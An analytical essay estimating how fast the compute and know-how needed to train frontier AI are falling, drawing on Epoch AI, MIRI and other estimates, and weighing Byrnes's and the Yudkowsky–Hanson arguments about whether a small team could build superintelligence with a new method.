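Anyone with enough money can rent the chips to train an AI model, and much of the science is public. The main obstacle to a small team training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, is the amount of compute required. Unlike enriched uranium and laboratory skill, compute has fallen in price for decades, and developers keep finding ways to use less of it. A training run that only a large company can afford today may therefore come within the budget of one person or a small team, though researchers disagree about how long that will take.

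### What training takes

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, or word fragments, and have a computer predict each token from the ones before it. The computer then changes the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. This stage is called pretraining. Developers then teach the model to follow instructions and work through problems, which is called post-training.

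Researchers count training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A rule of thumb for pretraining is

*C* = 6*ND*

where *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which makes six.

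Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models *N* counts only the parameters used. Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training the model took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens by the formula.

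Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To turn that into time, assume that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 40 per cent of its theoretical peak, because chips spend much of a run waiting for data and for one another. The time on one chip is then

(2 × 10²⁵)/(4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds

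or about 1,600 years. Eight chips, which fit in one server, would take 200 years, and 10,000 chips would take 58 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the bill is about $28 million either way.

A small team might hope to make up for a lack of chips with patience, but very long runs are a bad bargain. Chips and methods improve in the meantime, and a team that starts later can use the better ones. Epoch AI has used a simple model of this cost to estimate the longest sensible run. In one version of the reasoning, a team has to finish *T* years from now and keeps whatever chips and methods it starts with. If the same money buys more effective training at a continuous rate of *r* per year, a run that starts in year *t* achieves an amount proportional to

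(*T* − *t*)*e*ʳᵗ

The best length for a training run is 1/*r* years, where *r* is the natural logarithm of the combined yearly improvement from cheaper chips and better methods. If chips contribute a factor of 1.5 a year and methods a factor of 3, the combined factor is 4.5. Then *r* is ln 4.5, or about 1.5, and the best run lasts about eight months. In that time, eight H100s do about 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is 1/300 of the compute used to train GPT-4.

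### The frontier in 2026

The largest frontier models now take far more compute to train than GPT-4 did. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the assumptions above, that run would take about 40,000 chip-years and cost about $700 million. The dollar figure shows only the scale, because Epoch labels its Grok 4 estimate speculative and newer chips would lower the cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if fivefold annual growth continued until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as they use now.

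Much less is public about the models of 2026. A table that Epoch AI published in May leaves training compute blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the year's other closed models, whose parameters outsiders can't download. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question on whether anyone will pass 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, developers often treat the exact amount of compute they use as proprietary. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate what a run cost or be certain whether a later run has used more compute than Grok 4's.

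Researchers fill such gaps with guesses. The developer of GLM-4, a Chinese model from 2024, said it had trained the model on ten trillion tokens but did not give its size. Epoch AI combined the token count with a speculative outside estimate of 200 billion parameters and got 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model was half that size, it took half the compute. When even the token count is missing, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its test scores. Those estimates can't be used to measure how efficiently developers turn compute into capability, because the method already assumes a level of efficiency.

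Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Cloud providers rent out part of the rest. A small team would therefore have more trouble paying for chips than finding them, though the leading developers may take a larger share of supply in future.

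### Experiments, failures and running costs

The final training run is only part of what a first builder pays for. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to a 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI. Developers find this out by running large experiments, some of which produce nothing they can use, and few say how much they lost on failed runs. Epoch AI has compared what OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on final runs with their total spending on compute for research and development. If final runs took up a quarter of that total, for illustration, a $28 million run would belong to a $112 million programme.

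Data and staff cost extra. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments where models learn by trial and error, according to the same newsletter. A team that follows them can skip many failed experiments if others have published what works, and can get some of the data cheaply by having an existing model write it.

Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. Each token takes about 2*N* operations, because the model's parameters no longer need adjusting. For Qwen3-235B that is 4.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the model would have to process about 110 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did. A company with hundreds of millions of users can reach that total, but a small team won't. Memory is the tighter limit. At one byte per parameter the model fills 235 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the team needs at least three chips.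 The eight-chip server, which would take two centuries to train GPT-4, can run a capable recent model today for about $16 an hour.

Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts the running cost roughly tenfold. If a large company pays for that training and then releases the model, small users get the savings for free. Extra computing when a model runs can also substitute for some training, since a model can often solve harder problems if it computes for longer before answering. A small team can use this to make up for some of its model's weaknesses, but it has to pay for the extra computing on every task.

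### How fast the requirement falls

A given level of AI capability becomes cheaper to reach as hardware and software improve. Hardware has improved more steadily. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and at that pace a 10,000-fold fall in cost takes about 23 years. Better algorithms and training data have reduced the compute needed much faster, but researchers disagree about how much faster.

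The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and other researchers studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year that is usually rounded to 3. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A later calculation with updated data gave a wider range for the yearly fall, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

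Twenty-one months later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They first combined 1,324 results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. Then they assumed that the score *S* depends on training compute *C* as follows:

*S* = *k* ln *C* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the software. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used one recipe throughout. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer content with the same score could therefore let ln *C* fall by 0.297/0.168 each year, which means dividing the compute by

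*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is *k*, which rests on only 12 models. The three Llama generations gave rates of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best software instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

The highest well-known figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In December 2025 its Technical Governance Team directly examined the least compute developers had needed to reach various test scores between 2023 and 2025, and fitted a line through the record lows for each score. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, its author expected a fall of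 about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Why the estimates differ

The biggest difference is in what the researchers were trying to measure. MIRI wanted to know how quickly followers catch up, so it counted models that had learned from stronger ones. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew had been distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a larger model. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capability with 3 per cent of the compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so a team with no stronger model to learn from can't expect the same reduction.

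The periods differ too. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, and only up to 2023, while many later models get much of their ability from post-training, including practice at step-by-step reasoning. The choice of test also affects the result. Discussing earlier work on image recognition, Epoch AI points out that a harder target makes better software look more important, because older methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach it.

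MIRI's method is especially sensitive to the models at either end of a line. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and, by Epoch's account, about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. That is implausibly fast for software progress, and it is more likely that xAI used an unusual amount of compute. Looking for the model with the least compute at each level also favours models whose compute has been underestimated. Developers also increasingly train for the popular tests, which makes newer models look better than they are.

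The statistical approach also has problems. One of Ho's papers assumes that every developer has equally good software on a given date. According to Epoch, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high, though he thinks it could also make the estimate too low.

Evidence on prices mostly supports the lower figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better software cuts the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a test of science questions 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

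A few older models show how training bills have fallen in practice:

| Target | Fall in training cost | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 93 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet image test | $1,000 to $5, 2017–2021 | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-3's performance | To a tenth in two years, by one company's claim | 3.2-fold |
| GPT-2's score on 22 tests | $43,000 to $73 in seven years | 2.5-fold |

The ImageNet and GPT-3 figures come from Pilz and colleagues, and the GPT-2 figures come from Karpathy's note. The annual rates are calculated from these figures. All three rates include the effect of cheaper hardware, so better software alone reduced costs by less.

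The Epoch newsletter, whose author worked on some of the estimates, gives a guess of about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. That is reasonable for the field as a whole, but a small team's rate depends on what it can copy. Rates of 3 to 6 seem more realistic for a team that trains from scratch, while MIRI's figures seem more realistic for one that can learn from somebody else's stronger model.

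### From $100 million to $10,000

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor *g* each year and chip prices stay the same, the cost reaches $10,000 after

*t* = ln(10,000)/ln *g*

years. The last column of the table adds the long-run improvement in hardware of 1.5 times a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years, better software only | Years, with cheaper hardware too |
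|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| 6-fold | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| 16-fold | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Even at the slowest rate, an ordinary private budget could pay for the training run in under a decade. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. It warns that one consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and that limits on compute would then probably stop working.

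But none of these rates has to continue. If the compute needed to train a model like GPT-4 fell 60-fold a year, a single H100 could do the training in about a minute after five years. That is hard to believe, so a rate like that must be temporary. If the compute fell threefold a year instead, the same training would still take one H100 six and a half years after five years of decline.

Algorithmic improvements may also save more compute in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary of the experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the results are extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the overall reduction in compute exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from two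 changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and amount of data. The paper concludes that frontier developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small builders' gains have been closer to the gains in hardware.

If this is right, the table overstates what small teams can do, because much of the measured progress came from developers using the same few inventions at ever larger scales, which a team with $10,000 can't afford. But the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The 2024 study by Ho and others found little sign that progress depended on scale, and the 2025 paper had too little data to check, so it assumed that progress didn't depend on scale.

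*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests the opposite for small models. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more compute, and finds that better techniques had their largest effects below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period studied. The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments on scale tested changes to a model's design and training, while the 8,000-fold figure also includes each developer's own techniques and choices that benefited a single model.

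Developers have had little reason to focus on small runs, because they could usually buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting shortage of compute might lead researchers to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past trends don't reliably predict how far that could go, and they would not reflect a wholly new method.

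Progress also varies by task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the best score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. Limits fitted to earlier models also held for later ones on four of six tests, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. A developer with a fixed budget therefore gained much more in some subjects than in others, although tests on which scores are already near the maximum can hide improvement.

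Hardware could also get more expensive. If a few companies buy most new chips, small buyers may pay more even as the chips improve. The $10,000 in the table covers only one successful final run and leaves out the experiments, the data and the people who know what to do when a run goes wrong.

### Downloading a model

A team doesn't have to wait for the price of computing power to fall if somebody releases a trained model. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch's capability index than Grok 4 had six months earlier. Epoch estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/86 as much as Grok 4's. At the prices assumed above, the final training run would have cost about $8 million. Some individuals could pay that, but anyone can download the trained model without paying for its training.

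In May 2026 Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier study that covered 2023 to October 2025. If the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with, the lag is six months.

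Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where an attacker's advantage may matter most.

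Even when open models lag closed ones by only a few months, the gap in capability can be large. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses a different index, found in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had caught up with GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the best closed model by then scored 60.

A lone actor who can download an advanced AI doesn't need to be able to build one. If a company built an AI that outperforms people at most work, and another company released an equivalent for download some months later, one person could run it on a rented server. Running enough copies to do the work of a large organisation would still cost a lot. This route also depends entirely on companies releasing their models, which they could stop doing at any time, although they can't recall what people have already downloaded.

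### Whether know-how is scarce

If compute keeps getting cheaper, the next obstacle might be knowing how to use it. Oliver Sourbut, who wrote the memo to AISI on what helps followers, argues that this knowledge is already widespread. He thinks most AI techniques are simple once somebody has found them, and that they spread quickly. He also thinks competent engineers well outside the leading companies can see the likely ingredients of a more general AI, such as better memory and training on longer tasks. He had a plausible research path in mind himself by 2021, and he thinks several later advances were predictable in outline.

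As an extreme case, Sourbut imagines someone simulating evolution in a large virtual world until general intelligence appears. The code could be fairly simple, but nobody can afford to run it yet. He concludes that most capable engineers are behind the frontier only because they lack the money for compute or the desire to build such a system.

Sourbut concedes that a list of promising ingredients is not a finished design, and that builders still have to work out the details by experiment. That matters if some ideas can be shown to work only in large runs, because people without much compute could then know the outline and still not know which version works. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Practical knowledge therefore seems to be unevenly spread even among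 professionals, although results also varied a good deal within single companies, which suggests that luck or different aims explain some of the gap.

Widespread knowledge would not put small teams in front, because of the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe: better methods help the largest developers too. The equation that Ho and colleagues use shows how large their lead could be. Give two developers the same software, so that *b* is equal, and let one have 10,000 times as much compute. Its score is higher by

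0.168 × ln(10,000) ≈ 1.5

units, which is about one and a half times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Better software raises both scores by about 0.3 units a year, so the smaller developer needs about five years to reach the level where the larger one is now. But the frontier has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, because the leaders also buy more compute. If that continued for five years, the gap would grow from 1.5 units to 2.8.

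Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' advantage to grow because they have increased their spending faster than everyone else and employ many researchers whose discoveries they can keep to themselves. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first in the models of large developers, whom governments can find and regulate. Defenders then have until those capabilities spread to others to prepare. By the calculation above, a small team that trains its own model from scratch would take years to catch up, but the lag between the leading models and open-weight ones suggests that defenders may have only four to seven months.

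## Whether a new method could bring advanced AI within a small team's reach

The falling costs described so far come mostly from improvements to language models. A different kind of AI might need far less compute from the start. If somebody discovered one, a small team would not have to wait for prices to fall or for a company to release a model. The hard part would be finding the idea, as it was for Wiles. People who write about AI risk call this scenario a "brain in a box in a basement".

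### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated the scenario on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most, and thought a small group that had them could build a program that improved itself and became superhuman within months or even days. Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's view as one in which many people improve many technologies over decades, and each invention gives others something to build on.

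They disagreed partly about what intelligence consists of. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that academic subjects often reduce to a few simple principles, but living things and industries improve through many small changes, and he expects intelligence to be more like them. He also thinks human language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain, with no clear difference in its basic design. If he is right, large groups have the advantage because they can work on many pieces at once. Groups that trade pieces will also outpace a group that makes all its own, and a secretive team can safely trade very little.

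Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that whoever first achieved an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Yudkowsky also said that governments' attempts to develop AI seemed to produce nothing, though he allowed that this might change. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* calls it puzzling that he apparently thought an organisation as small as MIRI could beat Google or the United States Department of Defense. A commenter on Hanson's post thought a better example of how to get ahead in secret was the National Security Agency, America's very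 large signals intelligence service.

### Byrnes's version

Language models came from companies with large budgets, and many researchers took this as evidence against Yudkowsky's scenario. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, defended much of it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can carry out ambitious projects without human help, such as founding a company and building it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue. A superintelligence would reason much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

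His case has five main claims, and he supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Support in the essay |
|---|---|
| Language models will never become AGI | A belief that he says he won't argue for |
| A much better learning method exists | Argued from the human brain |
| Training needs about one gaming graphics card | A guess, with the reasoning left to another essay |
| The last stretch to superintelligence takes 0 to 30 person-years | Argued in outline, but the number is a guess |
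| Tens of thousands of actors could then build it | Follows from the low compute, if the method becomes known |

The argument from the brain is the best developed. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet this one design let people invent farming, science and computers, none of which had any obvious connection to life on the African savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered.

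The brain proves that general intelligence is possible without a data centre. It is weaker evidence that a few people could find the method, since decades of neuroscience and billions of dollars have not revealed it. The missing method may also be closer to current AI than Byrnes thinks. A comment on his essay cites Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning and believes that AI researchers have already figured out much of how the cortex works. If he is right, much of the remaining gap might be a matter of scale.

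### One graphics card

Byrnes bases his guess about compute on his views about which calculations the brain performs. He estimates that the method would need a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022, with GPT-4 as his reference point. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s in practice, since a single gaming card might take many months. Under the assumptions used earlier for GPT-4, ten H100s would take 58 days and cost about $28,000 to rent. A well-off small team could afford dozens of such runs, even if many failed.

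Byrnes's guess could be too low by a factor of ten or more without putting training out of reach. A commenter on the essay estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, 15 times Byrnes's figure, and that this much compute cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. But another commenter argued that counting arithmetic operations is misleading, because the brain's strength lies in moving signals between a huge number of connections. He thought it might take 5,000 modern chips to match a brain by that measure, which would cost $240,000 a day at $2 per chip per hour. The chip count came from a chatbot and he had not checked it, so it mainly shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of measure.

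### Thirty person-years

The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years excludes the research needed before the new method does something impressive that language models can't. Byrnes thought in 2025 that the method was "probably 5 to 25 years" away. After that point, ten people could do 30 person-years of work in three years. Byrnes notes that the same progress takes millions of person-years of research in AI 2027, a forecast that assumes language models lead to superintelligence.

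Byrnes gives several reasons for expecting so little work. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, so they become useful early but may struggle to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, much as the program AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human player takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more. Developers could also make a brain-like AI larger and faster, or run many copies. He can't think of an obstacle that would let the method produce impressive results and then hold it below superintelligence for long.

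Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that a less efficient version would come first. He gave the example of an AI that needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. Using the lifetime estimate above, that is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Only a large developer could train it, and that developer could start using it for AI research while the method still needed too much compute for small teams. Greenblatt expects this to happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He adds that programs took many years to go from ordinary to superhuman play in chess and Go. He estimates that strongly superhuman play in Go took 30 to 300 times as much compute as play at a skilled human's level.

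People disagree about whether a partial version would work at all. One commenter reasoned that because evolution proceeds by small steps, each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it first appeared, so an AI with only some of the parts should be somewhat capable. Someone else answered that people copying a finished design may add the parts in a different order than evolution did. For example, a person who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes's timetable depends on the steam engine being roughly the right comparison, while Greenblatt's requires only that an incomplete or inefficient version does something useful. Most technologies have developed that way.

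### Why nobody has found it

A far better method would be worth a fortune, so the fact that nobody has found one yet is some evidence that none exists. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake. But he points to inventions that arguably could have been made much earlier, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved in 2025, might turn out to have a simple proof.

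The Riemann hypothesis has since become a more awkward example for Byrnes. Levent Alpöge's proof shows that, as Byrnes suggested, a problem can go unsolved by very able people for more than a century and then be solved. But Alpöge found the proof with the help of a language model, the kind of AI that Byrnes expects to fall short.

Many researchers expect language models to reach superintelligence before any other method is ready. Byrnes disagrees and says we will probably find out "quite soon", but he offers no further argument and accepts that he could be wrong. This leaves a large gap in the argument for small teams. If a company gets there first by spending more on language models, a cheaper method found later would still let more people build superintelligence, but it would already exist by then.

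### Whether AI agents will find it first

The big laboratories might also discover the new method themselves, using AI agents. Byrnes predicted that language models would help with the search only in the way other research tools do, such as Google or PyTorch, a standard software library for machine learning. He also said he wasn't sure he cared who made the discovery, because his main concern was the dangers that would follow. But a small team's chances depend heavily on whether a company with thousands of agents finds the method first.

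The evidence from 2026 suggests that his comparison understates what AI can do. Claude proposed arguments to Alpöge for a proof, and AI translated half a million lines of code under one engineer's supervision, neither of which a software library can do. But agents have done much worse at open-ended research. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, they dropped good ideas after small, weak experiments.

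Searching for a new learning method resembles both kinds of task in some ways. An agent can train a small model and measure its performance, which gives it a quick check that doesn't depend on its own judgement. That should favour agents when a better method scores higher straight away. But Byrnes expects his method to look unimpressive until it is nearly complete. An agent that drops methods that score badly in early tests would discard it, and a company that judged its researchers by the same scores might too.

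The 2026 results are therefore better evidence that agents will improve existing methods than that they will find the new method Byrnes has in mind. They still weaken the case that a small team could build advanced AI, because a small team can usually afford fewer agents than a large company and may not get unrestricted use of the strongest models.

### How much compute new methods have needed

Past inventions give some idea of what a small team could discover on a small budget. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements to pretraining used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they were based on. For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and recorded how many operations per second the hardware could perform.

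The improvements often took little compute. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On the assumptions used above, a single H100 could run them in about 28 hours, for $56 in rent. Nine of the 36 improvements used negligible compute, mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and so didn't require training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, used hardware with almost 600 times the capacity of the transformer team's.

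Barnett concluded that researchers could have developed about half of the improvements using no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible on hardware equal to eight H100 chips, which a small team can afford to rent. Much of the science behind leading models therefore did not require a large company's computers.

Barnett's figures are a minimum for the computing power that researchers used, because he counted only published experiments. He left out failed attempts, earlier work that an invention built on and later tests at larger scale. He also had no data on inventions that companies keep secret. However, the discoveries could have required less computing power than his figures suggest, because researchers who had plenty of chips may have used more than they needed.

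Discovering improvements has also become more expensive. Excluding those that used negligible compute, the compute used to discover each improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold a year, but Barnett estimates that chip performance per dollar improved only 1.3-fold. If the trend continued to 2028, the median improvement would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1.4 million at today's assumed prices. A rich small team could pay that for one success, but perhaps not for the failures before it.

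### Gains that appear only at scale

An invention can be cheap to discover and still be of little use to anyone without a large computer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and six others, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures the benefit of a new method as a function of scale. If the old method uses compute *C*, the new one matches it with *C*/*f*(*C*), so *f*(*C*) is the factor saved. Suppose that the reducible part of a model's error falls as *C*⁻ᵅ with the old method and as *C*⁻ᵝ with the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives

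*f*(*C*) = *kC*^(1 − α/β)

where *k* is a constant. If α and β are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the saving grows with compute. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, a run 1,000 times as large gets eight times the saving.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, changing one component at a time and comparing the resulting families of models across sizes. Components added to the transformer since 2017 gave modest compute savings that did not grow with scale. Switching from the older LSTM to the transformer gave a saving that did grow, which the researchers extrapolated to about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017.

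They also found that savings from separate improvements don't simply multiply. Multiplying the individual estimates gave a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM in small models, but they measured only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they didn't test, the total stayed below 100-fold.

For runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the revised version of the paper extrapolates a total saving of 3,360-fold. Epoch AI's summary gave a figure of more than 20,000-fold for larger runs. The move to the transformer (352-fold) and the better balance between model size and data (3.7-fold) account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only about 20-fold.

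This evidence partly supports both sides of the 2008 debate. Most of the measured progress came from one or two big changes, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Hanson had told AI Impacts that examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his view of intelligence, and the transformer looks like one. But those who could afford huge training runs gained the most from it, which favours large groups for a different reason from the one Hanson gave.

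Small teams may also have trouble recognising what they have found. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method could even do worse than its rivals in small runs but better in large ones, so a team with a few chips would discard it. The transformer did not have this problem, since it already reduced the computing needed several-fold in the smallest tests. The more common difficulty is that a method shows only part of its benefit in small runs. DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest version of Llama 3.1, but according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the improvements that helped it most work best at scale.

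Byrnes read an earlier version of the paper as mild support for his view. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that once researchers have a new method, they quickly get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. Apart from the transformer and the corrected balance of model size and training data, he thinks better learning algorithms have reduced the computing needed by less than tenfold since 2018. If his brain-like method behaved the same way, it would need little refinement after it first worked. He admits that he has never trained a language model and that the analogy isn't strong evidence.

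The experiments can't settle whether Byrnes is right, because they cover inventions only up to 2023 and compare two methods that both learn by predicting text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the past importance of scale as only weak evidence that past trends are a poor guide to the future. A wholly new method could save the most computing power in small runs, as Byrnes expects, but the largest known improvement saved more in large runs.

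### Published research and the last piece

A small team doesn't have to invent every part of a new method. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that a lone hacker might supply one missing idea, but this depends on the rest being public. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) examines how ideas become public. Knowledge of an algorithm is what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Once somebody publishes it, copies cost almost nothing. Companies publish partly because the best researchers want to build a reputation, and staff and interns also carry ideas between companies when they move.

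Bostrom also points out that copying a published idea takes time and effort, so its originator can stay ahead for a while even without patents or secrecy. Companies do research partly to gain "absorptive capacity", the ability to understand and use what others discover. A small team of experienced researchers may have this ability, but outsiders may not recognise the important paper among thousands.

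Openness helps the large developers as well. Byrnes expects the new method to come from researchers who experiment with small models and post their papers and code online. If they publish every step, a secret team can add the last piece without having developed the others, but so can a company with far more people looking for it. The secret team has an advantage only if it finds the missing piece sooner, or if companies ignore the approach because language models are making them money. Byrnes thinks companies will probably ignore it, since the new method will earn little until it can do things that language models can't.

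His estimate of tens of thousands of potential builders depends even more on openness. A team that made the final discovery and kept it secret would be the only one able to use it until the team published it, someone leaked it or others discovered it independently. Low training costs mean that many people could repeat the work once they know the method, but they are weak evidence that many could find it.

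### What would count for or against Byrnes

Nobody has shown a working brain-like AI, but so far this is only very weak evidence that no method for building one exists. Suppose that Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years from 2025 is right and that every year in it is equally likely. There is then a 75 per cent chance of still seeing nothing by 2035. If no such method exists, that chance is 100 per cent. Ten years without a discovery would therefore reduce the odds in Byrnes's favour by only a quarter.

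A positive result would be much more informative. The best evidence for him would be an AI that was trained on a few chips, learned without imitating human text, and did useful intellectual work that language models can't do. If a few people then made it superhuman within two years, he would have been right about nearly everything. An earlier but weaker sign would be a simulation of the cortex that outperformed existing AI at even one practical task, since he describes today's simulations as toys with no practical use.

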